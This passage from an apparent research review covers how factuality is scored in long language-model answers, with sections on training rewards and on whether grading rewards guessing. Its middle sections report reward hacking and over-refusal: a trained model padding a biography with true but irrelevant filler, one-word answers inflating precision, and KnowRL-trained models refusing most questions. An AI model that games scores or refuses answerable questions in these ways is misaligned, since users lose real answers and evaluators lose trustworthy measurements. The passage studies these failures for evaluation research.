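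In one example, the claim is that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found too little evidence to judge the claim. FaStfact found a table of yearly sales and rejected the claim because growth varied from year to year, which is a poor reason. A better one is that the table implies average growth of about 37%. The difference between the two verdicts also wouldn't affect the score, because both count as unsupported.

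The snippet-based pipelines scored above the reference, more likely because of their claim lists and lenient verdicts than because of thin evidence. Thin evidence usually makes a verifier reject true claims, so it should lower scores.

Amatya and colleagues found signs that VeriScore is too strict. Two of them labeled 300 of its claims, and where their labels matched, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The two findings are compatible because this audit checked only claims that VeriScore had extracted. A pipeline can reject too many of the claims it extracts and still overrate a text if it misses false claims or repeats true ones. The audit also used different texts, which were answers from a small model that got many facts wrong.

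FaStfact's score looks better than it should. The annotators started from its output and left about 87% of its claims unchanged, so a different but equally good list of claims would be scored as less accurate. Its overall error is also only 0.012 because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. FaStfact scored biographies at 0.677 against a reference of 0.522, and answers from HelloBench, a set of open-ended tasks, at 0.774 against a reference of 0.889. Across the five sources, the average error was about 0.07.

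Wan and colleagues object to a fixed K, partly because F1@K doesn't penalize padding beyond it. They replace K with K′, the number of claims that annotators find in the particular response, and define recall as

$$R = \frac{2}{1+e^{\gamma|S-K'|}}$$

where γ sets the size of the penalty. This works for comparing pipelines on the same text, since repeated claims can push S above K′. It is less suitable for comparing models, because a response consisting of one true claim has S = K′ = 1 and gets a perfect score. Preventing that was the reason for adding recall to precision in the first place.

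### Changes in level and changes in order

A pipeline that overrates every model by ten points gives wrong scores but the right ranking. The ranking changes only if the errors differ between models. Suppose model A is truly better than model B by d, and the pipeline overrates them by b_A and b_B. It then puts B first if

$$b_B - b_A > d$$

Extraction errors depend on which model wrote the text. Wan and colleagues used a language model to find claims that VeriScore had missed. The missed claims amounted to 9.5% of the number extracted for DeepSeek-R1's answers and 18.7% for GPT-4o's. Under F1@K, these omissions would lower GPT-4o's recall more, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

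In the clearest comparison of score levels and model rankings, Amatya and colleagues scored an untrained Llama model and five versions that they had trained with different factuality methods. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33 but did not change the ranking of the six models. However, the one credible improvement over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant when K was raised slightly, from 20 to 23 for biographies and from 19 to 21 for general instructions.

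Other scoring choices did change the order of the models. One trained model had the highest precision on the general instructions, at 62.4%. After a filter removed irrelevant claims, its precision fell to 47.1%, tied for last among the five models that wrote long answers. Those gaps weren't statistically significant, but they would still reorder a leaderboard. On biographies, switching the evidence from web search to Wikipedia moved two trained models from below the untrained one to above it, and one of these differences was significant.

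Rankings are more stable when two pipelines work alike and the models differ greatly in quality. Rajendhran and colleagues scored 12 models with VeriScore and with VeriFastScore, a small model that extracts and verifies all the claims at once. The scores correlated at 0.94 across models but only 0.80 across individual responses. The faster score is therefore less trustworthy for judging a single answer than for ranking models.

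We can learn little about hedging from these correlations. VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, so it probably treats hedges in much the same way, just as OpenFActScore shared FActScore's way of splitting text. VeriFastScore also sometimes joins unrelated clauses into causal claims that the text doesn't make.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) compares rankings from automatic verifiers with rankings from human labels. For the system Flan-PaLM-540B, people found an error rate of 67.4%, while six verifier setups estimated 57.8% to 61.2%. If the verifiers were equally lenient toward every system, the estimated error rates would be too low but the ranking would not change. The paper therefore also compares systems in pairs and counts a "major error" when a verifier finds a significant difference in the opposite direction from the human labels. This tests a ranking better than a correlation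 does, because a correlation can be high even if two close competitors have swapped places.

The reversal between models A and B follows from the arithmetic. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of how hedges are scored, so it is still unknown how often such reversals happen on real leaderboards.

### Factuality scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and adjusts to get a higher reward. If the reward is a factuality score, the model can learn to exploit its weaknesses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that training for precision tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. Its own reward, based on VeriScore, tries to prevent this:

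$$\frac{S}{1+|C|} + \lambda_1\log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and J depends on how a language model judges the response against a reference answer. In the published results, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies and from 60.2% to 79.7% on general instructions, where the number of supported claims per answer also rose from 30.7 to 36.9.

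Amatya and colleagues, who call this method FactGRPO, got much weaker results with it. Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, and the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth. But they ran only about 11% of the published training steps and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so their results are weak evidence against the original result.

Their analysis of the reward is more convincing. Adding a claim raises the first term on average if the claim's chance of being supported is above S/(1 + |C|), so adding a truism almost always helps. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model produced a statement that it had no information, followed by claims that garden designers plan gardens and consider the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term. The opening statement alone would have scored zero because it contains no claims.

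However, the experiment doesn't show that training taught the model to add such filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the trained models that wrote at length. The relevance filter also made many mistakes. Among the claims it marked irrelevant and on which the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% as irrelevant.

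The table compares all five methods. FLAME rewards precision, and FactAlign rewards F1@100. KnowRL and FAITH mainly reward correct short answers and some refusals. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Average precision | SimpleQA questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 81% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 85% |
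| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 81% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 41% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 82% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it answers in about one word. FactGRPO declined far fewer questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 18% to 9%. The VeriScore reward probably wasn't the cause, because the model already behaved this way after the first training stage, in which it imitated example answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, however, it declined more questions than the untrained model.

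Training on F1@100 had mixed effects on length and detail. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with FactAlign, but without some of the original data. Its answers shrank from 705 to 593 words, while claims rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per 100 words. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell. The model released by FactAlign's original developers did better, making about as many claims as its starting model but with 19% fewer unsupported ones and 6% more supported ones.

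*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with the VeriScore reward and with a binary reward that penalizes a response if any part of it contradicts the retrieved evidence. Filler can't raise the binary reward, but a model has a strong reason to omit doubtful facts. With 20 independent claims that are each 95% likely to avoid a contradiction, a response would pass only 36% of the time. An advantage of the binary reward is that the verifier judges the response itself, including words like "probably", though it would still need a rule for whether "probably 1931" contradicts evidence for 1932.

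Amatya and colleagues measured refusals but not hedges within answers, so the effect of these rewards on words like "probably" remains unclear.

### Does grading encourage guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary benchmarks lead models to guess. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

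The argument needs adjusting for long text, because a guess with a low enough chance of being correct lowers both expected precision and expected F1@K. But if the extractor removes hedges, a model gains nothing on either score by saying that it is guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With a chance p of being right, answering is worthwhile if

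$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the second, but the formula gives 3.)

If "probably" counts as "I don't know", model A leads model B by 12 points to 8 with a penalty of 1, but B leads by 6 to 4 with a penalty of 3. The lead changes at a target of 0.7 because A states ten more claims outright than B, seven of them true and three false. A reader who can tolerate a 30% error rate on those extra claims should prefer A.

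Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Accuracy with the check | Net score with the check |
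|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The check improved every net score but reduced every accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. The scoring rule also changed the order. Claude was last on accuracy but narrowly second on net score, because it declined about a third of the questions while GPT-5 declined about 7%. (The researchers warn that they didn't design the test as a controlled comparison between models.)

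When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved both measures. But the comparison without a penalty is less informative than it looks, because it tests a different technique. The models had to answer every question in that case, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of two answers.

Models don't always respond sensibly when told the penalty. In the 2026 tests, they declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty grew, and that explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. This is a good objection to relying on prompts, but it doesn't refute the argument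 about incentives, because models trained to answer everything may need retraining before they respond to a new rule.

Researchers disagree about how to get that response. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt, along with norms of honesty and humility. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow different targets, because training with a fixed penalty produces only one attitude to risk. An earlier attempt at such training did not make models behave differently at different targets.

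Badly chosen rewards can also make a model too cautious. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so a model earns more on average by refusing whenever its chance of being right is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of questions. The model released by KnowRL's developers refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10% for its starting model. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric excludes refusals, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

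Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target and that the framework's three categories (correct, wrong and "I don't know") don't cover hedged answers such as "I would guess". The framework can mark a long response wrong for a single falsehood, which would be very harsh, but they suggest counting errors instead. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies their approach to individual claims, so that a model can flag a doubtful step without abandoning the whole answer. That suits long text better, although a flag conveys less about the model's confidence than a well-chosen "probably".

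### Making scores comparable

Papers that publish a factuality score should also report the average number of extracted and supported claims, the share of refusals, and how they treat responses without claims. Readers could then spot cases like FAITH's one-word biographies and the KnowRL model's two correct answers. Amatya and colleagues also recommend reporting scores that account for relevance and releasing code that matches the paper.

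Readers need to know the exact extractor and verifier, including their prompts, and how the pipeline handles hedges, conditionals, links and repeated claims, because extractors differed widely in MedScore's tests and in Wanner and colleagues' work. They also need to know the value of K, the evidence source, and whether the verifier received snippets or full pages. The version of the question set can also affect scores. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, which shifted scores by about 19 points for identical model weights.

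Evaluators should also score competing models together on the same prompts and report an uncertainty range calculated with each response as one unit. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model in separate runs, which could have been noise. A paired run on 190 prompts showed almost the same gain, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 4.2 points, so the improvement was probably real.

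Evaluators of hedged text would help readers most by publishing separate counts of true and false claims for flat and hedged statements. Model B, for example, has 9 true and 1 false flat claims, and 6 true and 4 false hedged ones. Readers can use these counts to calculate every score in the opening table, and can choose a different K or a different value for "probably". If the evaluator also releases the claims with their original sentences, readers can check whether the extractor kept the hedges.
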